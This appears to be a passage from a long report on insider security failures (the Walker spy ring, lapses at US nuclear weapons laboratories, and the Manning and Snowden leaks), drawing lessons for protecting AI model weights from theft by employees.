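In July 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected and told the FBI that Walker's information had allowed the KGB to decipher more than a million messages. He said the KGB considered the operation the most important in its history, and that a high-ranking KGB official had told him it would have been "devastating" to the United States in a war. *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying* reports that a prosecutor cited Yurchenko's account at Whitworth's sentencing. The figure of a million messages became the standard measure of the damage.

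Yurchenko's knowledge was secondhand. The KGB had kept the case so secret that he heard of it only after Walker's arrest, when his superiors wanted his advice on what had gone wrong. He went back to the Soviet Union that November. Smith thinks the true number was probably much higher, but he is counting messages that the Soviets intercepted and could have deciphered. Nobody outside the KGB knows how many they actually deciphered.

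It is also unclear how old the messages were when the Soviets read them. Walker claimed he had mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully. He said the KGB had never pressed him for current or future lists and had advised him to avoid future material. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him. But Smith thinks many of the messages were months old when the Soviets deciphered them, and so had little tactical value. Walker made two deliveries a year, so the KGB could read messages as they were sent only if he stole the keys well before the Navy used them. He did so at least once, on his first day.

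Walker's effect on the Vietnam War is disputed too. Kalugin said North Vietnam had benefited from the material, and some observers believe it gave warning of B-52 strikes. Solomatin, who later helped decide what intelligence Moscow shared with its allies, said Hanoi got little, and only in general terms, because the KGB wanted to protect its source. USNI News finds Solomatin more convincing. His explanation also fits how the British hid their success against Enigma behind cover stories.

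Old messages could still do a lot of harm. Smith thinks the worst damage was that the Soviet Navy learned from them where it was behind and what direction American weapons development was taking. Solomatin made a similar point when he compared Walker with Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet agents. Moscow could use each name only once, he said, but over the years it learned from Walker's material how the American military thought.

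The Navy had warnings. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they should not have, and he privately wondered whether the codes had been compromised. When officials investigated, they usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines.

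Smith compares this to Germany's refusal to believe that Enigma had failed. The NSA was responsible for securing the American systems, so it may have been slow to suspect them. Replacing the machines across the fleet would also have been very expensive, and Walker and Whitworth would have told the KGB about the new ones.

### Why the controls failed

Walker received his Top Secret cryptographic clearance as a petty officer and passed a psychological evaluation for people with access to nuclear weapons. Both came years before he started spying, when his record was good. He later forged papers to show that the Navy had renewed his clearance. A proper reinvestigation might have reached his wife, Barbara, who had known about the spying almost from the start.

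Laura Heath, an Army major, examined the fleet broadcast in a 2005 master's thesis for the Army Command and General Staff College. Her abstract, reprinted in Whitecaps' *Master's Thesis* (2005), describes personnel investigations as cursory, often delayed and based largely on hunches. Far too many people had access to the keys, and the Navy had divided responsibility for security among many organizations, which left gaps between them.

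Her most important finding is that the audits were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". An inventory shows whether a card is missing, but Walker could photograph a card and put it back. An inventory of model weights would also fail to detect copying.

A two-person rule might have worked better. A retired Navy cryptologist, commenting on a blog post by Bruce Schneier (2005), recalled that the Navy began to require two-person control of cryptographic material after Walker's arrest. He said one group of staff had the combination to the outer safe and another had the combination to a second safe inside it, which made scheduling a nightmare. His recollection suggests that before then a lone radioman could often take out a key and photograph it. Even the new rule would not stop two spies who worked the same shift, and Walker and Whitworth had once served together.

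Smith says the NSA's procedures would have been good enough if everyone had followed them, while Heath argues that the system's design made it effectively impossible to detect or stop a rogue insider. The forged clearance supports Smith, but Heath is right about the keys, because even perfect records would not have shown that someone had photographed them.

Some Navy veterans criticized Heath's thesis for confusing the KW-7, which handled two-way messages, with the KWR-37, which received the broadcast. The mistake doesn't weaken her argument about access, because Walker also sold keys for the broadcast.

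### How the FBI found out

Barbara Walker found a grocery bag of classified documents within a year of her husband's first sale. He admitted what he was doing and took her along to one of his drops. She often threatened to turn him in, but did not for many years, even after they divorced in 1976.

Whitworth nearly exposed the ring first. In May 1984 he began writing to the FBI in San Francisco as "RUS", offering to reveal a longtime spy ring in exchange for immunity. He sent four letters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge in Whitworth Spy Trial OKs Use of Disputed Letters*. But he never came forward, and the bureau couldn't identify him.

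That November Barbara finally spoke to the FBI. The agent who interviewed her in Massachusetts noted that she had drunk a large glass of vodka and resented her former husband, so he judged her story needed no follow-up. The Boston office filed his report, and it might have stayed in the inactive files if a supervisor had not checked them a month later and sent it to Norfolk, where agents opened an investigation. Walker's daughter Laura told them he had tried to recruit her when she was in the Army.

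The FBI tapped Walker's phones, followed him, and arrested him on May 20, 1985, after he left 127 classified documents from the Nimitz at a drop in Maryland. Barbara had tipped off the bureau, but the KGB did not believe this and suspected one of its own officers. The Navy's security system contributed nothing to the discovery, which came more than 17 years after Walker's first sale.

John and Michael Walker pleaded guilty. John received a life sentence and Michael received 25 years, of which he served about 15. Courts convicted Arthur Walker and Whitworth, sentencing Arthur to life and Whitworth to 365 years. John and Arthur died in the same prison in 2014, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022).

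### Keys without paper

The two-person rule made it harder to copy a paper key, but getting rid of the paper was a more thorough fix. With over-the-air rekeying, a control station encrypts a new key and sends it by radio straight to the cipher machines, so no clerk has a card to photograph. David Winters, another commenter on Schneier's post, links this method directly to the Walker case and says it meant abandoning the old way of producing, distributing and handling keys.

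The Navy later adopted the Electronic Key Management System, which uses computers to generate, distribute and track keys. This makes Walker's method much harder to use, because keys can travel encrypted and staff don't need to see them.

But people still run the system. The U.S. Navy's policy manual for key material, *EKMS-1E* (2017), warns that departing from its procedures can endanger national security. It also keeps separate two-person rules for sealed authentication material. Navy inspectors still check commands and their contractors under the rules in the *EKMS 3D Inspection Manual* (2015). Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the repair has worked, since Walker's thefts also went unnoticed for years.

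Electronic keys would not have stopped Michael Walker, who copied documents that he could read without any key. Whitworth also stole messages that the Navy had already decrypted.

A developer that encrypts its model weights faces part of the problem the Navy had, which is protecting the key. The encrypted file may be too large to smuggle out easily, but the key is tiny, and an employee who can copy both has the model. Hardware that releases the key only to approved chips would keep it away from employees, much as the Navy tried to do. But unlike the Navy, which could replace a stolen key, a developer cannot change weights that a thief has already decrypted.

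## Security lapses at US nuclear weapons laboratories since 1999

The United States designs its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque. A few plants make the parts, and one of them, Y-12 at Oak Ridge, handles the enriched uranium. The Department of Energy owns these sites and hires contractors to run them. The laboratories resemble the state AI project that advocates have in mind more closely than any other American institution does. They do advanced research on some of the world's fastest computers, employ thousands of scientists with security clearances, and hold secrets that foreign states badly want.

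### The 1999 reports

On May 25, 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published the Cox Report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on American long-range missiles. It dated the first thefts to the late 1970s and judged that Chinese spies almost certainly still had access to the laboratories. It believed the stolen data had saved China years of work on the small warheads needed for road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles.

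The best evidence of the theft was an official Chinese document that someone brought to the CIA, outside China, in 1995. It contained design information on the W-88, the small and very advanced warhead of the Trident D-5 submarine missile. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but American analysts still concluded that the design information was real. The theft probably took place between 1984 and 1992, so the United States learned of it at least three years late, and only because China chose to reveal it, for reasons that are not clear.

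The committee also argued that China could not have developed modern warheads alone, since it had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. The test count is weak evidence by itself, because a latecomer can avoid approaches that failed for other countries, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s.

Some of the committee's own members thought the report went too far. John Spratt, a Democrat, said it was "a reach" to claim that the stolen secrets put China's designs on a par with America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* objects more narrowly that the only design data the United States knew for sure it had lost concerned the W-88 and the W-70, and that the W-70 was not one of its most advanced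 warheads. No one knew whether China had blueprints, and most experts doubted that it had obtained the full set of drawings for the W-88's several thousand parts.

The intelligence agencies had been more cautious that April. They agreed that China had obtained secret warhead data by espionage and had probably sped up its program as a result. But they could not tell how much spying had contributed compared with published research, conversations with foreign scientists and China's own work.

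President Clinton had meanwhile asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. A panel led by the former senator Warren Rudman wrote *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999) in 90 days. The panel had no mandate to decide whether particular acts of espionage had occurred. It thought the evidence supported "plausible inferences" but did not amount to proof, and that nobody might ever know the actual damage.

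The panel was much surer about the Energy Department, and called its record on secrecy the worst its members had ever encountered. It thought the laboratories' guards and fences were mostly good, and some of their physical security technology was among the best in the world. The weaknesses were in vetting, counterintelligence and protecting information. Computer networks at the weapons laboratories were still "riddled with vulnerabilities", according to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999).

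### Wen Ho Lee

By then the search for the source of the W-88 data had focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on computer codes in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. The FBI had first noticed him in 1982, when he telephoned a scientist it suspected of passing secrets to China. Los Alamos fired him on March 8, 1999, two days after The New York Times described the investigation.

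When agents searched Lee's office computer that month, they found that in 1993, 1994 and 1997 he had moved a large collection of weapons files from the classified network to the laboratory's open one, and then copied files onto ten portable tapes. The files included programs that simulate how a nuclear weapon explodes and the data needed to run them. These codes were probably the closest equivalent to model weights that the laboratories held, because scientists had refined them against decades of tests and a thief could copy them in minutes. They were less useful to an outsider than weights are, since only an experienced designer could do much with the results.

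The laboratory's rules made it easy for someone who worked on both networks to move files from one to the other, and Lee's copies stayed on the open network for years without anyone objecting. The FBI could have found them much earlier. In 1997 it wanted a secret surveillance warrant, but Justice Department lawyers thought the evidence was too thin. The FBI lawyers handling the case did not know that Lee had already signed a form consenting to monitoring of his computer use.

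In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, many of which carried a possible life sentence. It did not charge him with giving the files to anyone. The government held him in solitary confinement for nine months. A senior weapons official testified that the files could change the global strategic balance, while a veteran bomb designer said that nearly all the information was already public. Then an FBI agent admitted that he had given the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's supposed deceptions. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, and the government dropped the other 58.

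Judge James Parker sentenced Lee to the time he had already served and apologized to him for the unfair way the executive branch had held him in custody. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and thrown the missing ones away. Agents dug through the county landfill but did not find them, and nobody has shown that a foreign government got them.

Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who reviewed the case for the Justice Department, found that the Energy Department's original inquiry was deeply flawed. It had led the FBI to believe that the W-88 leak must have come from Los Alamos and that Lee and his wife were the obvious suspects. But officials and contractors at many other places had the same information. The laboratory's former counterintelligence chief said that Lee's ethnicity was a major reason for singling him out. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6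 million to settle his privacy lawsuit.

Counterintelligence, the state tool that companies are least able to reproduce, performed poorly in the Lee case. Investigators spent years trying to tie Lee to a leak that may have come from somewhere else, and they missed the copying he had actually done.

### Lost disks, imaginary disks and a broken fence

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, members of a nuclear emergency team found that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held information for recognizing and disarming nuclear weapons. They turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. Investigators never publicly established who had moved them, and prosecutors charged nobody. Rudman's board had warned of huge gaps in the laboratory's security a year earlier and was not surprised, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old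 security report* (2000).

By then Congress had put the weapons laboratories under a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in March 2000 as a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department. Rudman (1999) had urged Congress to make the laboratories either semi-autonomous or completely independent of the department, and Congress chose the milder option. Clinton at first let the energy secretary and his staff also hold the NNSA's top jobs, which defeated much of the purpose of separating it from the department.

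In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos suggested that two classified disks were missing. An intern had also recently injured her eye with a laser. The director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work at the laboratory, and some of it did not resume until the following year. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had probably never existed. Staff had printed bar codes for them in advance and entered the codes in the inventory, and nobody had corrected the record. Inventories can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real spying, as the Navy's did when John Walker was copying its secrets.

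In October 2006, police answering a call at a trailer home in Los Alamos found evidence of drug making, and then classified papers and flash drives from the laboratory. The laboratory had not known they were missing. A young contract worker who had been scanning old documents there said she had taken them home to catch up on work, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. The NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, which had run Los Alamos until that June, and $300,000 against its successor. Government Technology reported that the larger penalty was the biggest the Department of Energy had ever assessed.

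A few years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found weaknesses in Los Alamos's classified network. According to Defense Daily, these included flaws in how the network identified users, encrypted secret files and checked that people were following the rules.

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several of the fences the Rudman panel had praised and reached the building at Y-12 that stores the country's highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the wall before a guard confronted them. The Energy Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that some security cameras had been broken for months and that guards had become used to false alarms. One contractor supplied the guards while another maintained much of the equipment. The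 inspector general later found that guards had seen the questions for a security test in advance. The activists wanted publicity and took neither uranium nor secrets, but a hostile team could have gone just as far.

### What inspectors have found since 2020

The laboratories' operators continued to face fines for lapses of this kind. In 2015 the NNSA proposed a $247,500 penalty for three classified-information violations at Los Alamos (Bradley and Tabirian, *DOE Issues Notices of Violation to LANL, Proposes $247,500 Fine*, 2015). The same year it cited Sandia's operator for letting classified information onto unapproved computer systems (Department of Energy, *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Sandia Corporation*, 2015).

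In another lapse at Sandia, someone brought unauthorized electronic equipment into security areas. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2022) proposed a $205,000 penalty against the contractor. Two of the three violations were the contractor's failures to assess itself thoroughly and to properly investigate what went wrong.

The most recent case is at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, which develops measuring equipment for the weapons program. Staff processed classified information on unapproved computers. The contractor, Mission Support and Test Services, discovered the problem in March 2024, and the Department of Energy opened an investigation in September 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025). In October 2026 the NNSA proposed a $196,350 penalty. One violation received the highest severity rating, which is for actual harm or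 a high potential for harm to national security. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026), officials have not said what the information was or whether anyone gained access to it. The NNSA proposed the penalty more than two and a half years after the discovery, which is longer than a frontier AI model keeps its value.

The Energy Department set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014, after the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, to spot employees, contractors and visitors who might misuse their access. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reported that more than eight years later the department had still not put seven required measures in place, although outside reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. For example, the department was not making sure that employees learned to recognize and report possible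 insider threats. It accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. By May 2026 it had completed five, including one to put the program under a single senior official, and partly addressed the other two, on tracking reviewers' findings and on deciding how much money and staff the program needs.

The department's unclassified networks are also poorly secured. According to Exchange Monitor, inspectors reported in August 2025 that the sites had closed 19 of 63 earlier cybersecurity recommendations. Hackers had already broken into NNSA systems through Microsoft's SharePoint software. In March 2026, the DOE Office of Inspector General described further weaknesses in its *Management Letter*.

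Since 2020 a Department of Energy order has banned employees of the department and its laboratories from joining talent programs sponsored by foreign governments, such as those China uses to recruit scientists. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) shows that the department had not consistently enforced the order. In June 2026 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, complained that the national laboratories had employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. The letter from Senator Lee's office (2026) covers all the national laboratories, most of which do no weapons work, and the senators gave no evidence that any of these people had seen classified information. Tilden, the department's intelligence and counterintelligence chief, has told Congress that the department vets every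 foreign national and strictly controls access.

Inspectors do not confirm every complaint. They investigated an allegation that weapons laboratories were publishing research in breach of export rules but did not substantiate it, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection Report*. An anonymous caller also said that a Los Alamos employee was reviewing documents for secrets without authority. Inspectors found that this had not led to any unauthorized release.

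In November 2025 Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, wrote to all staff that "past actions by NNSA-affiliated personnel" had undermined national leaders' confidence in the agency's ability to protect secrets. He did not say what had happened (Salem, 2025, *NNSA head Williams ‘saddened’ by compromise of classified info, according to memo*).

### Proven losses and broken rules

Very few of these episodes involved a confirmed loss to a foreign state, and the confirmed losses all happened before 1999. American officials are confident that China obtained design information on the W-70 and W-88 warheads, but they have never publicly shown who supplied the W-88 data, or even that it came from a laboratory. Peter Lee, a physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information in 1985 about using lasers to simulate small nuclear explosions. The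 government had declassified the subject by the time he was charged.

The two best-known prosecutions of Los Alamos scientists since 1999 involved no known loss of secrets. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left the laboratory in 1988, offered nuclear secrets to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015. Turab Lookman, a materials scientist, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his involvement in a Chinese talent program, but prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

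The remaining lapses broke rules but caused no known harm, and they should not be counted as thefts. They still show that secrets could leave the laboratories without anyone noticing. Wen Ho Lee's copies sat on an open network for years, and drug police found the 2006 files by accident. A competent spy would have been harder to catch than Lee or the person who took the 2006 files, so the absence of known thefts since 1999 is only modest evidence that there were none.

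The most sensitive systems have better protection. The classified weapons networks are air-gapped, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, though the laboratories now also run commercial AI models for their research. An air gap would have prevented Lee's method of copying, but it would not have stopped an insider from carrying out a flash drive.

### Why the lapses recurred

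The government owns the weapons laboratories, but contractors mostly run them. The Energy Department passes more than 90 percent of its funding to contractors, which have to manage research security themselves. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) argues that this decentralization makes research security harder to manage. The department also has fewer people to supervise the contractors, because it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, though the inspectors do not say how many worked on security.

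Fines and new contracts have not solved the problem. Los Alamos had a budget of about $2 billion a year when the NNSA proposed its record $3 million penalty, and most later penalties have been under $300,000. In 2006 the Energy Department replaced the University of California with a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel. Most of the staff stayed, and the police found the flash drives four months later. The use of contractors is probably not the main cause of the lapses, because John Walker stole secrets from the Navy, which the government runs directly with its own uniformed staff.

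Divided authority is a better explanation. In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described layers of officials among whom "scores" claimed responsibility for security and nobody had enough power to make a difference. The NNSA was supposed to fix this, but it has reorganized several times since its creation, most recently in 2022, according to HSToday's *GAO Calls for Updated Policy at the National Nuclear Security Administration*. In 2023 GAO found much the same problem in the insider threat program. The program's senior official sat in the security office, while the staff who analyzed suspicious behavior belonged to counterintelligence and reported separately to the energy secretary. The department did not put them under one official until December 2024.

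Rudman's panel also blamed a culture of arrogance. It found that officials and laboratory managers had learned to defeat reforms by waiting for secretaries to leave, since the Energy Department had had nine in 22 years. Energy Secretary James Watkins set up a task force in 1990, but the changes it called for lapsed when the next administration arrived. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of changes in 1996, and the department dropped it after he left. Officials even delayed a security directive that President Clinton signed in 1998.

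Scientists' resistance was sometimes justified. After the Lee case, the Energy Department extended polygraph tests to many laboratory employees, who protested that the tests did not work. In 2002 a National Research Council panel concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for screening large numbers of employees, and the department later cut back their use. The Lee prosecution also made recruiting harder. Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply to the laboratories, although Rudman's panel had called some foreign researchers there nearly irreplaceable. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) reported concerns that checks for foreign influence unfairly target scientists of Chinese or Asian descent, and found that no agency had assessed the risk of discrimination in its own process. The Energy Department rejected the recommendation to do so, saying it had designed its process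 to prevent discrimination.

Strict security can also do more damage than the lapse that prompted it. The laboratory put the cost of the 2004 shutdown at about $120 million, while the NNSA's estimate was as high as $370 million. Nobody had tracked the spending, so the true figure is unknown. GAO found that the shutdown had disrupted almost all major weapons programs, though they had recovered by late 2005. Many scientists were furious, and Nanos resigned in May 2005. A weapons laboratory that mainly maintains an existing stockpile can survive several months of interrupted research. An AI developer in a close race would find that much harder, and its managers would be under strong pressure to keep work going while they looked for a missing disk.

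## The Manning and Snowden leaks

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 secret files to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked documents. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its documents. Nobody has publicly shown that either was working for a foreign state at the time, so they were leakers rather than spies. But a spy in either job could have taken the same files. Both leakers copied the files from networks that the government keeps separate from the internet.

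### How Manning copied the files

Manning arrived at a base east of Baghdad in late 2009, aged 21. She worked on SIPRNet, the military's shared network for information classified up to Secret. Her job included downloading, indexing and mapping reports of attacks and other incidents, according to the Army appeals court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The judges noted that she was by all accounts an excellent analyst for her rank. She had signed an agreement to use the network only for authorized purposes, protect classified information and install no unauthorized software, but the agreement relied on her keeping her word.

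Manning could read far more on SIPRNet than her job required. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators criticized government agencies for withholding information from one another, and the agencies began to share more. The State Department put its embassies' cables into a database that SIPRNet users could search. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network, and an analyst studying Iraqi militias could read American diplomats' cables from Iceland. The rules still required a "need to know," but in practice a clearance and an account were often enough to get access.

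The computers in Manning's workplace could write to discs. By her own account, she brought in a rewritable disc labeled as Lady Gaga's music, erased the music, and pretended to sing along while she copied files. She collected the cables with Wget, a free program that automatically downloads files from a list of addresses. She took nearly half a million incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, about 250,000 cables, files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and some battlefield video. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) gives the total as more than 700,000 documents.

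Manning sent WikiLeaks the first large batch of files in early 2010. The Army found out that May because she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had just met online, about the leak, and he told the authorities. WikiLeaks had published a video she had leaked in April, but officials had not traced it to her. The Army therefore took only about four months to discover the leak, and it would have taken longer if she had kept quiet. A senior sergeant had also written memos about her unstable behavior but had not sent them to anyone who could have taken away her access. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

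### Executive Order 13587

After the WikiLeaks disclosures, the government spent seven months reviewing how it handled classified information, according to SC Magazine's *White House order tackles insider threat post-WikiLeaks*. On October 7, 2011, Obama signed an order based on the results, *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011).

The order applied to every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks, and to everyone who uses those networks, including contractors. Each agency had to put a senior official in charge of sharing and protecting classified information, set up a program to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. A task force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had a year to write minimum standards, which would bind the whole executive branch. The secretary of defense and the director of the NSA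 became jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks and for checking whether other agencies followed them.

Obama did not want to reverse the increase in information sharing after 2001. The order begins by requiring agencies to share classified information "immediately with authorized users around the world" and to keep it secure. It left most of the responsibility with the agencies but added a steering committee and a coordinating office above them. The White House pointed out that the government had started making changes before the order, and the Pentagon had already disabled writing to discs and drives on most of its Secret-level computers.

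The task force issued its minimum standards in November 2012, four months after Snowden began copying files at the NSA, whose director shared responsibility for the government's technical safeguards. Congress later gave the intelligence agencies until October 2014, three years after Obama signed the order, to put the standards fully into effect on their Top Secret networks. When Snowden began, the order was in force, but the agencies had barely started to carry it out.

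### Snowden's access

The most detailed official account of how Snowden copied the files is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). To avoid interfering with a possible trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his coworkers, and relied instead on officials who had read interviews with the coworkers. The review's description of the copying draws mainly on the NSA's forensic work, so it is probably more reliable than the passages about his character.

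Snowden was a systems administrator for Dell, which maintained computers for the NSA. To keep a network running, administrators often need to open files that ordinary users can't. In March 2012 he moved to an NSA site in Hawaii, where his work included transferring large numbers of files between servers. He began copying files in bulk on July 12, using methods that needed no advanced computer skills.

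Snowden started with Wget, as Manning had, and a similar program called DownThemAll. Both were already on the classified network for administrators to use. He gave them lists of web addresses to download, and where the NSA had numbered its pages in order, a short script could collect them all. He also used his administrator's powers to search his colleagues' personal network drives. He persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, which gave him access to files he could not open with his own. One of those colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

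Snowden first saved the material on his own network drive. Another administrator noticed that the drive was unusually full and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. He still had to get the files out of the building, and the NSA logged everything users did on ordinary desktops connected to the network. In August he asked for a different kind of workstation, which only gave access to a virtual machine running on a server. The published review blacks out the technical details, but the committee concluded that this setup gave him a loophole and found no evidence that the NSA had known about it. He then moved the files to removable media.

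None of this set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic, because moving large amounts of data was his job. Such monitoring is least useful against people whose jobs involve copying files, and AI developers employ many of them, such as the engineers who move copies of a model between data centers.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst at the NSA for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk did not have the workstation he needed, so he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours to copy files there. He had no work reason to visit. The documents he had already taken included the questions and answers for a hiring test at the NSA's hacking unit. He took the test, passed, and turned down the job because he thought the pay was too low.

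### Warnings in his record

The vetting system had information about Snowden that never reached the people who needed it. He had worked for the CIA from 2006 to 2009, and his supervisor there recorded six counseling sessions about his behavior over about six months. When he applied to work at the NSA in 2009, its security staff checked a database shared by the intelligence agencies and found nothing against him. An entry about him appeared soon afterward, but the database didn't alert the NSA. Its contents are redacted in the published review, though the entry was serious enough for the CIA to refuse him access in 2010, when Dell wanted to put him on a CIA contract. He was nevertheless back at the NSA in 2012.

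A contractor reinvestigated Snowden for the government in 2011. The investigators did not verify his CIA employment or talk to his supervisors there, and the only character references they obtained were from his mother and his girlfriend. He took a polygraph test before moving to Hawaii. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second a few months before he began mass copying. Snowden's checks were recent, unlike John Walker's, but incomplete.

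The NSA learned of Snowden's theft from his employer and from the press. In May 2013 he asked for two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on May 31, and Booz Allen started looking for him the following Monday. On June 5, nearly eleven months after the mass copying began, the company reported him to the NSA and the Guardian published the first article based on his documents.

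### The disputed number

The committee wrote that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS, the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. That figure is the agencies' own estimate, which outsiders can't check, and it excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system. His tools collected whatever they found, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the material mattered. The committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything he had taken.

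By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of the files, less than a tenth of one percent. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone. The House Intelligence Committee says he has been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, but the passages that might support this are mostly blacked out. The committee also cited a Russian legislator who said, without giving details, that Snowden had shared intelligence.

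Government agencies disagreed about how much to treat as lost. As a precaution, the Defense Department examined all 1.5 million documents, and by June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them concerning military capabilities. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small part, mainly what had appeared in the press, and told the committee they had no plans to review the rest.

The House Intelligence Committee adopted its Snowden review unanimously (*Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report*, 2016). Snowden called it "artlessly distorted" (The Washington Times, 2016), and The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* called the public summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest". These critics mostly dispute what Snowden meant to do and how much harm he caused, and say less against the finding that copying the files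 was easy.

Supporters see both leakers as whistleblowers. Manning's files revealed far more civilian deaths than the press had reported, according to The Intercept's *Chelsea Manning Appeals Unprecedented Conviction* (2016), and federal appeals courts ruled in 2015 and 2020 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which Snowden exposed, went beyond what the law allowed. Critics say that neither leaker used the lawful channels for complaints and that most of Snowden's files had nothing to do with privacy. They also note that an Army appeals court found no First Amendment right to make Manning's disclosures, according to the Knight Institute's *United States v. Manning* (2018). Whichever view is right, someone who wanted to sell the files could have taken them from the same networks just as easily.

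### What the NSA repaired

The committee thought that a few simple controls would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of programs such as Wget, physically disabled removable media on the machines of people who did not need it, and required two people for any transfer of data to such media.

The Navy had brought in two-person control for its key material after Walker's arrest, but in 2013 one NSA administrator could still fill a drive with classified files without anyone else's approval. After Snowden's leak, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. It also monitored its staff for unusual activity and brought in independent audits. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, described these changes in AI Frontiers' *Can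 the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) and said the NSA had to recognize that "trusted insiders could pose real threats".

These changes were part of a program called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives. The NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. At Congress's request, the Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven that dealt with privileged users, the people whose accounts, like Snowden's, have special powers. In August 2016 the auditors judged that the NSA had properly carried out two, partly carried out two, and not effectively carried out three.

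| Initiative | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New model that limits administrators' access by level | Done |
| Count of administrators, with access removed from those who did not need it | Done |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly done; some high-risk users not covered |
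| Technology to monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Fewer privileged users | Not reduced |
| Fewer people allowed to move data onto removable media | Not reduced |

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce when auditors asked for it. Its list of people authorized to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency made everyone on that list reapply, compared the number of applications with an unsupported guess about the old total, and reported a reduction. The number of authorized people then rose steadily over the following year.

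NSA officials told the auditors that they had cared more about acting quickly than about assessing specific risks. The agency didn't complete a risk assessment until April 2016, after putting many of the measures in place. In its reply, the agency called the work a good news story and said the policy of "need to share" had changed how its customers and systems operated. It also objected that nobody can eliminate insider risk entirely. The auditors agreed, but complained that the agency had reported measures as complete when they were not.

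A redacted version of the audit became public in June 2017, after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Government Executive (2017). Two days before the auditors signed the audit, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, who had taken NSA secrets home for about two decades. The CIA was no further ahead than the NSA. In the month of Martin's arrest, the CIA's inspector general found that the agency did not yet require a physical token or similar second proof of identity from users of its main systems. A few months earlier, an employee had stolen the hacking tools that WikiLeaks later published as Vault 7.

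### Jack Teixeira

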